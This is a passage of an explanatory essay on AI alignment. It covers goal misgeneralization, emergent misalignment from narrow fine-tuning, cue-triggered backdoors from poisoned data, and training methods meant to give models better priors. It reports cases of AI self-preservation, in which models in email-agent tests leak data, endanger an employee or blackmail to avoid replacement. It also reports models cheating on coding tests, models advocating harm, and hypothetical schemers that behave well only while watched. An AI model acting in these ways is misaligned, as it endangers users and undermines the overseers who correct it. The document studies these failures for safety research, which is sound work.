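The 50 image classifiers went wrong in different ways, but *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that training can also favour the same unwanted hypothesis with every seed. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward only for getting the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" fitted the training data equally well. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles.

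*CoinRun* (2023) compared a similar agent with a policy that switches at random among three ways of moving right. The random policy got the coin 55.5% of the time. The trained agent did 3.6 percentage points better, and that may be only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

A little informative data made a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did far better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But a little such data isn't always enough. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always close to the top right corner but not always in it, the agent kept relying on the location, and stopped only when the cheese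 could appear over quite a large area.

They also ran an experiment very similar to Hubinger and colleagues' red door example. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training data didn't show whether colour or shape mattered, so the preference for colour came from the inductive bias of the network and its training. These are small networks in games that the researchers deliberately made ambiguous, and "go right" may be more of a habit than a goal. Still, the experiments clearly show that a correct reward doesn't determine what an agent learns to pursue.

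### Narrow training, broad misconduct

The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, a failure of language models that researchers didn't predict. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already been through safety training, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a small specialised dataset of 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples such as telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money, and advocating the eradication of humanity.

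Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Betley's team found the effect by accident and that existing accounts of training and safety don't explain why it occurs.

Most studies measure the effect with the same eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives Betley and colleagues' rates of misaligned answers as roughly 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and 4.7% for an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Drake and Eberstadt got 6.6% when they reran the recipe on the open model.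 Models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure answers to similar requests didn't show the effect.

Insecure code is a fairly weak trigger. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, then asked each model 168 questions from other areas, eight times each. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for medicine, 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sports.

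At least two hypotheses fit such data, "give bad medical advice" and "give bad advice about everything". The training set contains no questions about boredom or world government, so it can't distinguish between the two hypotheses.

Fine-tuning may cause broad misalignment partly by making a model forget its safety training, but forgetting can't fully explain it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public question site and found some broad misalignment even with the most upvoted answers, though more with the most downvoted. But Drake and Eberstadt measured how far fine-tuning moved a model's internal activity back towards its state before safety training, and found that the distance was about the same whether the fine-tuning code was secure or insecure. Some of the models that moved furthest back showed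 almost no broad misalignment.

### Why the broad solution wins

Anna Soligo and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). According to the summary in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), a model's weights have to change less for it to become misaligned in general than in one area only, and the general misalignment is more stable. Drake and Eberstadt add that, on Soligo and colleagues' account, the general solution also has the lower loss.

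The first two properties correspond to features that a Bayesian prior would favour. Suppose the prior over changes to the weights is a normal curve centred on no change, so that a change of length $r$ has a density proportional to $e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$. If the broad solution needs a change of $10\sigma$ and the narrow one a change of $11\sigma$, the prior favours the broad one by about 15 bits. Stability matters because a solution that survives small disturbances occupies a larger region of weights, which gives it more posterior weight, as the previous section described. This is a useful analogy, but fine-tuning isn't literally Bayesian.

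Soligo and colleagues were able to suppress the broad behaviour by adding a penalty to training. In the version that Kaczér and colleagues tested, training minimises

$$\text{loss on the new task} + \lambda\, D_{KL},$$

where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the outputs of the model in training and those of the original, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The penalty discourages any departure from the original model's behaviour that doesn't pay for itself. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo's team found that the protection was fragile, since the misalignment spread again after very little training without the penalty. That is what one would expect if the narrow solution is a place where training has to be held and the broad one is where it goes by itself.

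Kaczér and colleagues compared the penalty with mixing in ordinary, harmless examples amounting to 5% of the data. They chose examples that are much less probable under known misaligned models than under an aligned model. In the terms of the first section, these examples carry many bits of evidence against the broad hypothesis. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from a model with 7 billion parameters, with each figure taken from a single run.

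| Training data | Broad: no safeguard | Broad: KL penalty | Broad: chosen examples | Narrow: no safeguard | Narrow: KL penalty | Narrow: chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

The penalty cut broad misalignment by about 90%, but it also weakened the narrow behaviour the data were meant to teach. With the chosen examples, the model learned the narrow behaviour fully and very little else. So the network can represent the narrow hypothesis, and training readily finds it once the data count against the alternative. Similarly, a few displaced coins changed what the CoinRun agent learned.

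Without such data, searching harder for a narrow solution may not help. Zhang and colleagues tried to find one by using different schedules for the size of the training steps. On 24 test questions, some runs seemed to score up to 17 points better for alignment than others with higher training loss. On 200 or more questions, the largest such gap was between 1.5 and 4 points out of 100. They caution that all their runs may have reached the same solution.

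### How the training method changes the answer

Drake and Eberstadt found a case where the fine-tuning method affects how often a model trained to write insecure code becomes broadly misaligned. Most studies use LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complicated it can be. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the rate of broad misalignment was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. When they trained all the weights instead, it was about 0.3%. They suggest that a low-rank correction has too little capacity to build a dedicated mechanism for writing insecure code, so it strengthens a general disposition to misbehave that the model already has, which takes less capacity and also makes insecure code more likely.

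More capacity doesn't always lead to the narrow solution. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights on bad medical advice, the rate of broad misalignment was 22%, compared with 1% after training on good advice.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found much less dependence on method. They trained five models on unsafe advice or on flattery, using many different settings, and compared how often each model misbehaved on its training topic and on other topics. For any pair of topics, nearly all the results fell along one curve, whatever the model, step size, length of training or LoRA rank. The usual ways of restraining training reduced the spread of bad behaviour mainly because the model learned it less well. Training only the last three layers of the network did more for unsafe advice, giving a shallower curve for all ten pairs of topics,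 but it made almost no difference for flattery.

The two results needn't conflict. Drake and Eberstadt's contrast involved insecure code, and the peak at low rank disappeared in their models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. Mukherjee and colleagues used no model larger than 14 billion parameters. But predicting the outcome for a new model would require knowing which of these details apply to it.

### What earlier training contributes

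In fine-tuning, the existing model acts as the prior, so its state beforehand should help predict where misalignment will appear. Li and colleagues tested this on 822 user questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each question was from the average for the training data. The closer a question was, the more harmful the answers became after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure is somewhat inflated because they averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the best-performing network layer. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions and could explain 20% to 50% of the variation.

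*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the prior and measured the effect, which neither of the other two studies did. It used an artificial world where every task has an aligned and a misaligned version. Models first pretrained on data that included the misaligned version, then learned to use the aligned one everywhere, and finally learned the misaligned version of a single task. When that task was hard, misaligned behavior spread more to other areas if the models had seen more of it in pretraining. The ratio of this spread to the change in the task itself rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. This is the most direct evidence here that a model's early experience affects which hypothesis it later adopts, although the models and the world were both very simple.

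### Inferring who is speaking

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., December 2025), narrow training data led models to adopt a whole identity. Saxena (2026) describes one of the experiments in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*. Harmless facts about Adolf Hitler, which came with a special format, made up 3% of the training data, and the rest was normal. The models became broadly misaligned whenever a prompt asked for that format.

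Each harmless fact is only weak evidence that the speaker is Hitler, so a person checking the dataset one entry at a time would find nothing to object to. But the evidence adds up. If "the speaker is Hitler" starts 30 bits behind "the speaker is an ordinary assistant", and each fact provides half a bit in its favour, the two are equally likely after 60 facts, and after 80 the odds are about 1,000 to 1 for Hitler.

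To test whether the normal data had taught the models to limit the bad behaviour to prompts with the cue, Saxena trained three models on harmful medical advice alone, always with a request to put the answer between two tags. Since every example contained this cue, "always give harmful answers" and "give harmful answers when asked for the tags" fitted the data equally well. This time the models learned the narrower hypothesis. On unrelated questions, 12% to 23% of their answers were misaligned with the cue, compared with 1% or less without it. The misalignment was less confined to the cue after training on financial advice, where one model gave misaligned answers 16% of the time without the cue and 40% with it.

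So this kind of training spread bad behaviour freely across topics, but the behaviour mostly didn't spread past an irrelevant formatting request, which means that networks don't simply prefer the general solution. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a better summary, which is that a behaviour spreads widely if a model learns it in its usual role but tends to stay within an unusual role if the model learns it there. Zhao, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models under various system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. The further a prompt moved the model's internal state from its default, the more closely the new behaviour stayed tied to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other.

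Zhao and colleagues cite a case that OpenAI reported in 2026. Training had rewarded a chatbot for using metaphors about creatures while it played a nerdy character. The habit spread to its other characters, and the chatbot began to mention goblins in conversations where they didn't belong.

### How solid is the effect?

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, argue that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on good advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice had no effect. But the good answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again. They also failed to reproduce an abrupt change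 in the LoRA weights that earlier researchers had linked to the onset of misalignment.

This is good reason to distrust reports of a quick cure, but less reason to doubt the effect itself, which appeared in their own experiments. They also used only one model and mainly one dataset. Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence that surface features matter. When they changed the format of training data but kept the content, for example by rewriting medical advice as a coding task, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%.

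Li and colleagues also dispute the idea that fine-tuning switches on an "evil persona". If it did, the internal change should be similar whatever the training data. They found similar changes for medical and financial advice, but almost no similarity between the changes for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code change from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model worse. Drake and Eberstadt think there is a shared component, but that it explains only part of the misalignment. Removing the relevant direction from the internal activity of a model trained on bad advice reduced its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%.

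Domingues and colleagues question whether emergent misalignment is one thing at all. Their benchmark measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, flattery, discrimination and hostility to humans, using 3,202 test items. It excludes items from the area of the training data and scores each behaviour by

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{rate after} - \text{rate before}}{1 - \text{rate before}},$$

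the share of the possible increase that took place. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the usual eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Across the eight models, insecure code averaged zero on the usual questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. The usual questions can therefore miss a change completely.

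The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models shifted least, but I think this is only weak evidence that the problem is fading. Domingues and colleagues caution that LoRA reaches only part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture. Gemma 4, the other new model, had a low average but still shifted by 0.425 on deception. Each result also comes from a single training run, and D'Amour and colleagues showed how much can change with the seed.

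### From odd answers to catastrophe

A user might accept the broad hypothesis in Betley's experiment as a belief, since a person who read 6,000 pieces of code with undisclosed flaws might well conclude that their author was malicious. The designers object to the model then behaving like that author. A result from a technique called inoculation prompting supports this reading. The training prompt tells the model to misbehave, and the researchers remove the instruction before testing. Because the instruction already explains the bad answers, they are no longer much evidence about how the model should behave by default. Drake and Eberstadt found that this reduced broad misalignment from 4.75% to zero in their setting. In Kaczér and colleagues' smaller model, it only halved the rate for medical advice, from 19.8% to 9.8%. CoinRun is a clearer example of a gap between priors, since nobody would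 watch an agent collect thousands of coins and conclude that the coins didn't matter.

All these failures are also easy to see. The fine-tuned models give appalling answers to casual questions, though usually only in a minority of cases. They show no sign of pursuing an aim across conversations, and in most of the experiments the researchers deliberately supplied the harmful data. The catastrophic argument concerns a hypothesis that produces good behaviour whenever anyone is checking. Saxena's models come closest, because they would pass a safety test that didn't include the cue. But they respond to a phrase that a person put in the data, whereas a schemer would have to work out for itself when misbehaviour would serve its aims.

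The success of small corrections is only partly reassuring. Moving the coin in 2% of levels worked because the designers knew its position was the problem and could easily change it. Kaczér and colleagues could choose their 5% of harmless examples because they already had misaligned models to compare against. If two hypotheses differ only in a situation that nobody has thought of or can safely create, the designers have no examples to add that would distinguish them.

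## Can an AI be given a prior closer to its user's?

If nobody can supply examples that separate two hypotheses, the remaining option is to change which one the AI favours. Proposed methods include learning a person's prior and training the AI on it, adding documents to a language model's training data, and designing agents whose conclusions depend less on their own place in the world. Experiments with added documents have had mixed results, while the other two approaches are still mostly theoretical.

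### Learning a person's prior

Christiano proposed the most direct method in 2020 and called it "learning the prior". He wanted a prior good enough that no reasoner inside it could outcompete it. Suppose we have a labelled dataset $D$, such as forecasting questions from the past few years, and want predictions about a different dataset $D^*$, such as questions about the next few. If we train a network on $D$, its predictions about $D^*$ will depend on its own inductive bias. If $D$ were small, a person could read all of it, learn from it and make the forecasts. When $D$ is far too large to read, the method tries to recover the forecasts that the person would make if they could read it all.

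It does this by searching for a body of background claims, $z$, such as a few pages of assumptions, trends and estimates. The best $z$ is

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \left[ \log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P_H(y \mid x, z) \right].$$

Here $P_H(z)$ is the probability a person assigns to the claims $z$ before seeing the data, and $P_H(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability they assign to the answer $y$ in case $x$ if they assume the claims are true. This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, arranged so that the person never has to think about more than one example at a time.

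Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation*, explains the method with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, but some huskies in the new ones are on grass. The labellers know what dogs are but not what the breeds look like. "A husky is a big, fluffy, wolf-like dog" fits the labelled photographs, and so does "it's a husky if the bottom half of the picture is mostly white". A network may well learn the rule about white pixels, which a person would find absurd. The procedure has four steps:

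1. People compare pairs of candidate instructions and say which is more plausible. A model learns to imitate these judgements, which gives an estimate of $P_H(z)$.
2. People look at a photograph and a set of instructions, and say how likely each label is if the instructions are correct. A second model learns to imitate them.
3. A search uses the two models to find the instructions with the highest total score. People keep judging the instructions that the search is currently considering, so that the models stay accurate for them.
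4. People use the winning instructions to label a random sample of the new photographs. A third model learns from those labels and does the rest.

People generalise from photographs with snow to photographs with grass, and each model only has to imitate them on the kind of case it saw in training. Suppose the network's inductive bias favours the white-pixel rule over the wolf-like-dog rule by 10 bits, and a person's prior favours the wolf-like-dog rule by 30 bits. The labelled photographs provide no evidence either way, so ordinary training selects the white-pixel rule and Barnes's procedure selects the wolf-like-dog rule.

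That assumes people can apply both rules equally well. Suppose they give the correct label a probability of 99% when they only have to check for white pixels, but 95% when they have to judge whether a dog looks like a wolf. Each husky photograph then favours the white-pixel rule by about 0.06 bits, so around 500 photographs cancel the 30-bit prior. Barnes recognises that words may not convey well what a breed looks like, and suggests adding diagrams.

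The method can also miss rare failures. Suppose the third model learns from $N$ human answers and then answers $10N$ more questions. If it gives a disastrous answer at random to one question in $10N$, it has about a 90% chance of answering the first $N$ without a disaster and about a 63% chance of at least one disaster afterwards. Christiano accepts that the method only ensures good answers on average and that designers would need something else to catch rare failures. He argues that without such a method, they couldn't even tell which answers were good.

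### When the claims are too long to read

A few pages of claims can't hold everything a large network learns from its data, so an AI restricted to them would perform worse than an ordinary network. Christiano therefore suggested that $z$ could be as large as a library. People would use it with the help of debate, in which two AIs argue about what $z$ implies and cite relevant passages, or amplification, in which AI assistants break a hard question into easier ones. Another model would generate any part of $z$ on request, so nobody would write it out in full.

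*Notes on Learning the Prior* (Becker-Kahn, 2022) reports that, about a year after his proposal, Christiano said he had mostly moved away from this picture and now expected $z$ to look more like the structure of the network that ordinary training would have produced. Barnes had already described a version of this, in which $z$ is a neural network with notes attached, such as "neuron 327 detects dogs' ears". With such notes, even a blind person could label photographs by checking whether the detectors for a fluffy coat and pointed ears were active, whereas with text alone they would need instructions for calculations on individual pixels.

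But the notes might be wrong. A network whose snow detector was labelled "husky detector" would do just as well on the training photographs. People have to use their own prior to catch the error, for instance by noticing that the supposed husky detector responds to white ground and not to ears, tail or coat. Becker-Kahn suggests that imitative generalisation may then become an interpretability project, an attempt to work out what an ordinary trained network has learned. Designers who could do that reliably might not need the rest of the procedure.

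The search also needs a value for $P_H(z)$, the probability that all the claims in $z$ are true. Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Hubinger studied this problem in a 2022 essay, "Learning the smooth prior". Suppose $z$ makes 1,000 claims and a person is 99% sure of each. The chance that they are all true is about 1 in 23,000 if the claims are independent, but 99% if they all restate the same fact. $P_H(z)$ therefore depends on how the claims are related, but people can only hold a few of them in mind at once.

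This would be manageable if each claim depended on only a few others, but Irving gives a reason to think that any one claim could be closely related to a very large number. Some language models generate sentences from points in a smooth internal space, where small steps produce small changes in the sentence. A series of these steps could gradually turn a claim about huskies into a claim that ripe tomatoes are red. Neighbouring sentences would mean almost the same thing, so there would be no natural place to draw a line between the two unrelated claims at the ends.

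Irving wondered whether the probabilities of all small groups of claims, say all pairs, might still be enough to work out the probability of the whole. Becker-Kahn shows with a four-sided die that this can't be true in general. Take the claims "the result is 1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4". Any two of them are true together with probability 1/4, and so are all three. If we replace the last claim with "2 or 3", any two are still true together with probability 1/4, but all three never are. A dishonest debater could quote the figures for pairs to support a false conclusion about the whole. Becker-Kahn thinks researchers could try to classify such cases, and then either ban the misleading arguments or make sure each has a simple rebuttal. Nobody has yet shown that this is possible for a $z$ of realistic size.

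### Would a human-like prior be enough, or even necessary?

Even with an ideal $z$, the model that imitates people's answers could have aims of its own. Becker-Kahn points out that the method idealises by treating training and later use as draws from the same source. A capable model might track the date, or work out that nobody can modify it any more, and then change its behaviour.

Shah raised the same concern in 2020 and suggested that a human-like prior might be unnecessary, because designers need some method of inner alignment anyway and that method might also deal with unsafe priors. This reply is plausible for the danger that most worried Christiano, a reasoner with its own aims inside the model, but it is weaker for the husky example. A network that relies on white pixels needn't contain an agent, so a method that finds and removes hostile agents would leave the mistake in place.

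Barnes calls imitative generalisation more a research proposal than an algorithm, which still seems fair. It is valuable mainly because it defines exactly what it would mean for an AI to generalise from a person's prior.

### Same examples, different lesson

Designers can also change a language model's prior by changing the text it is trained on. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model identically, on conversations that expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. The preferences were consistent with valuing affordable things, with valuing American things, and with just having tastes in cheese.

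Before fine-tuning, one copy read synthetic documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other read documents that attributed them to pro-American values. After fine-tuning, the first copy favoured cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Both copies were fine-tuned on the same data, so it couldn't account for the difference. This is the $f_1$ and $f_2$ problem from the first section in a real language model, and the designers chose the answer by changing the prior.

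### Alignment pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to a model's expectations about AI. Much of what people write about AI describes systems that deceive their makers or seize power. A model trained on that material may expect AI assistants to behave this way, and so behave this way itself.

To test this, Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a late stage of pretraining that uses higher-quality data. One model got ordinary data, and another got data filtered to remove most discussion of AI. Two more got the ordinary data plus synthetic documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs behaved well in the documents given to one of these models and badly in those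 given to the other.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. The researchers had generated thousands of documents about similar situations for 2,671 of the questions and none for the other 1,503. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers before post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant.

| Training data | Questions with related documents | Held-out questions |
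|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time on the questions with related documents, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs, after both had the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. The extra documents lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

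Guessing would produce 50% misaligned answers, so the ordinary model may not have had much of a consistent view. If we treat the rates as probabilities, the documents shifted the odds by only about three bits. The researchers also trained each model only once. A commenter on *Alignment Pretraining* suspected that much of the effect came from how closely the documents resembled the test questions. The held-out questions partly address this, but they share the format of the others and also come from writing about AI safety. The added documents also gave no protection against emergent misalignment when Tice and colleagues tested for it.

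### A failure to generalise

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's commercial reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, one copy was trained on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, with no safety training, so that any difference in behaviour would come from the documents.

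On the questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. The gaps mostly disappeared on tests less like the documents. In chat tests, which included real conversations that tend to provoke deception, the copy that had read about good AIs and the copy that had read about bad ones usually scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither. In tests where the model worked as an agent, such as coding problems it could pass only by cheating, all three copies had about the same average score.

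OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the topic of misalignment more prominent, however the AIs in them behaved. It also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few and that earlier training might work better. Still, the result seriously weakens the hope that stories about good AIs give a model a generally better prior. It suggests that a model can learn what the AI in such a story would choose without becoming more likely to make that choice in its own work.

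### Does it matter when the documents come?

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested whether a model should be trained on its intended values from the start of pretraining. They inserted first-person comments, averaging 53 tokens, into about 10% of the pretraining documents, which added about 0.55% to the training data. In each comment, an imagined assistant reflected on the text so far in light of a written constitution, a list of the values it should have. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only in midtraining.

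The models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. The model that had the comments from the start followed the constitution more closely and made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. The model that had them only in midtraining showed no improvement on the dilemmas. Starting early was 19 percentage points better on the dilemmas in this experiment, but had been only about 4 points better in a smaller one with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens.

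This may help explain OpenAI's result, since its models were trained on the documents only after ordinary pretraining. It seems to conflict with a result from Tice and colleagues, though their questions were much closer to their documents. They found that, after post-training, models given the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training did nearly as well as models given them throughout (15.2% misaligned answers against 13.2%). Minder and colleagues also found that midtraining was enough for one purpose, resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

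However, the post-training consisted of 300,000 short conversations with no reinforcement learning, so the experiments didn't test whether the early advantage would last through the kind of reasoning training OpenAI used. The benefit also shrank when the conversations didn't match the personality in the comments, so a good prior apparently has to be connected to the assistant's role before it affects what the assistant does.

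### Documents that explain, examples that demonstrate

Training agents on both documents and demonstrations has produced more encouraging results. Li, Wichers and colleagues used a test in which a model runs a company's email, learns that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. They trained models on documents explaining why an AI shouldn't place too much weight on its own survival, and then on ordinary conversations that showed the intended behaviour. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one 32-billion-parameter model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on either the documents or the conversations alone left the rate much higher.

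The prior mattered most when there was little fine-tuning data. With the documents, one model needed about one-fortieth as many conversations to reach the same result. But when Li, Wichers and colleagues gave the other model up to 80,000 conversations that included written reasoning, it did about as well without the documents. Learners with different priors likewise come to agree when the data bear on their disagreement. Since both versions scored close to zero by then, the test may also have been too easy to show any remaining difference.

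*Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports similar lessons from Anthropic's own models. Training on prompts very like a blackmail test greatly reduced blackmail in that test, but didn't improve scores on a separate assessment. Training on documents about the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved behaviour in tests that looked nothing like the training material. Anthropic also found that training on a small set of conversations in which the model advised users on ethical dilemmas reduced harmful agentic behaviour in its tests to zero.

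In a further experiment, Anthropic took versions of a small model that differed in their earlier training and gave them all reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions that started out better aligned stayed better aligned throughout. OpenAI's reasoning training wasn't aimed at harmlessness, so the two findings are compatible. Later training may preserve a good prior when it encourages the same behavior and weaken it when it doesn't.

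Designers can also target a single value. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) extends the approach to compassion for animals, using a few thousand samples and an 8-billion-parameter model. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) report that a model trained on synthetic documents scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for one trained on instructions and answers. The documents' effect also survived later fine-tuning better. However, *Alignment midtraining for animals* acknowledges that the comparison is between whole training pipelines, so the format of the data may not be the only cause of these differences.

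### What a good example rules out

One critic of alignment pretraining argues that a story in which an AI behaves well is consistent with both an honest AI and a schemer waiting for a better opportunity. If both hypotheses predict the story equally well, reading it doesn't change the odds between them. The same argument applies to demonstrations.

Stories can still provide evidence against some schemers. Suppose a hypothesis predicts that the AI will turn on people in 1% of stories. Each story without a betrayal provides about 0.0145 bits of evidence against that hypothesis, so 1,000 of them provide 14.5 bits. A defender of the method suggests writing stories in which an AI has had power and good opportunities for many years and still hasn't betrayed anyone, since a schemer that never acts isn't much of a danger. But the stories would provide no evidence against a hypothesis that predicts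 betrayal only in a situation no writer thought of.

These experiments all measure behaviour in situations the researchers could construct, so they don't settle the question. They show that documents can change which of two familiar hypotheses a model prefers, but it is much less clear that documents can lower the weight of a hypothesis nobody has described.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting, the treatment for emergent misalignment introduced in the previous section, leaves the model's prior unchanged and changes what the training examples are evidence for. Suppose each of 6,000 examples of insecure code provides 0.01 bits of evidence for a malicious assistant over a helpful one that follows its instructions. Together they provide 60 bits, enough to overcome a strong prior in favour of the helpful assistant. If every training prompt asks for malicious behaviour, both kinds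 of assistant would write the insecure code, so the odds stay close to the prior odds.

But the model still learns the bad behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested models that had been trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The models didn't show broad misalignment when they were given no instruction or were told to be helpful, honest and harmless. The instruction "You are evil" brought it out fairly easily. Prompts about writing code also brought it out to some extent, even when they asked for secure code.

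The models had therefore learned to misbehave under a wider condition than the designers intended. The method also requires designers to know which bad trait the data will teach, so that they can name it in the prompt.

### Why two agents with the same prior can disagree

Kosoy proposes designing the AI so that small differences between its prior and the user's lead to small differences in what they conclude. Ordinary agents can fail to meet this condition even if their priors are formally identical. An agent like AIXI has hypotheses about its own actions and observations, so if Alice and Bob both use the same formal prior, Alice's is about what Alice will see and Bob's is about what Bob will see. Each treats its own viewpoint as special, which makes their priors different in practice. Kosoy calls such agents Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of the mind from the world.

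Simulation hypotheses show how large the difference can be. In the example in the fifth section, the direct hypothesis of an AI, here called Alice, took 700 bits and the simulators' hypothesis took 600, including 180 to specify which data to copy. Bob is in the same room, but has so little influence that simulators have no particular reason to copy his data. Specifying his data takes 320 bits, which brings the simulators' hypothesis to 740 bits for him. If his direct hypothesis also takes 700, he is almost certain that he is in the real world, at odds of about a trillion to one, while Alice is almost certain that she is in a simulation. Sharing everything they see would not bring them to agree, because neither hypothesis makes a wrong prediction.

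Infra-Bayesian physicalism is meant to remove this difference. Suppose one possible universe contains simulators who want to reproduce what Alice sees. Alice watches Bob closely, so a convincing simulation of her view has to run Bob's program too. Under Bob's theory, he might be anywhere a copy of his program is running. He therefore expects to find himself in the simulation too, and gives that universe about the same probability as Alice does.

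*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* generalises this into the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture. Under this conjecture, two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly shared evidence, will arrive at similar posteriors. If it is true and the user reasons like a physicalist agent, a physicalist AI would come close to epistemic alignment without an exact copy of the user's prior.

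One objection is that the simulators could save effort by using a crude copy of Bob, good enough to fool Alice but not to count as Bob. Kosoy replies that the copy would have to be very good to fool Alice, and that designers could let the AI accept an approximate copy as the user.

### Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy's proposed use for the conjecture is an alignment method called Physicalist Superimitation. "Superimitation" means taking another agent's way of behaving, working out what it is trying to achieve, and pursuing the same goals more effectively, for example with more computing power. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would

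1. find all the agents that the hypothesis contains, using the fourth section's measure of how well behaviour achieves a simply described goal;
2. identify which of them is the user, and discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one;
3. infer that user's utility function.

It would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility, measuring utility under each hypothesis by the values of the user it found in that hypothesis. In a more complex version, the AI also infers each possible user's prior and bargains between the possible users.

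Kosoy imagines the AI starting up in a room with one person, who can read everything it displays while it watches them through a camera. The AI would identify this person as its user because each quickly affects what the other does, and no other agent has such a close connection to the AI at that point. The AI would infer the person's values only from their life before this meeting, so it would gain nothing by changing what they want.

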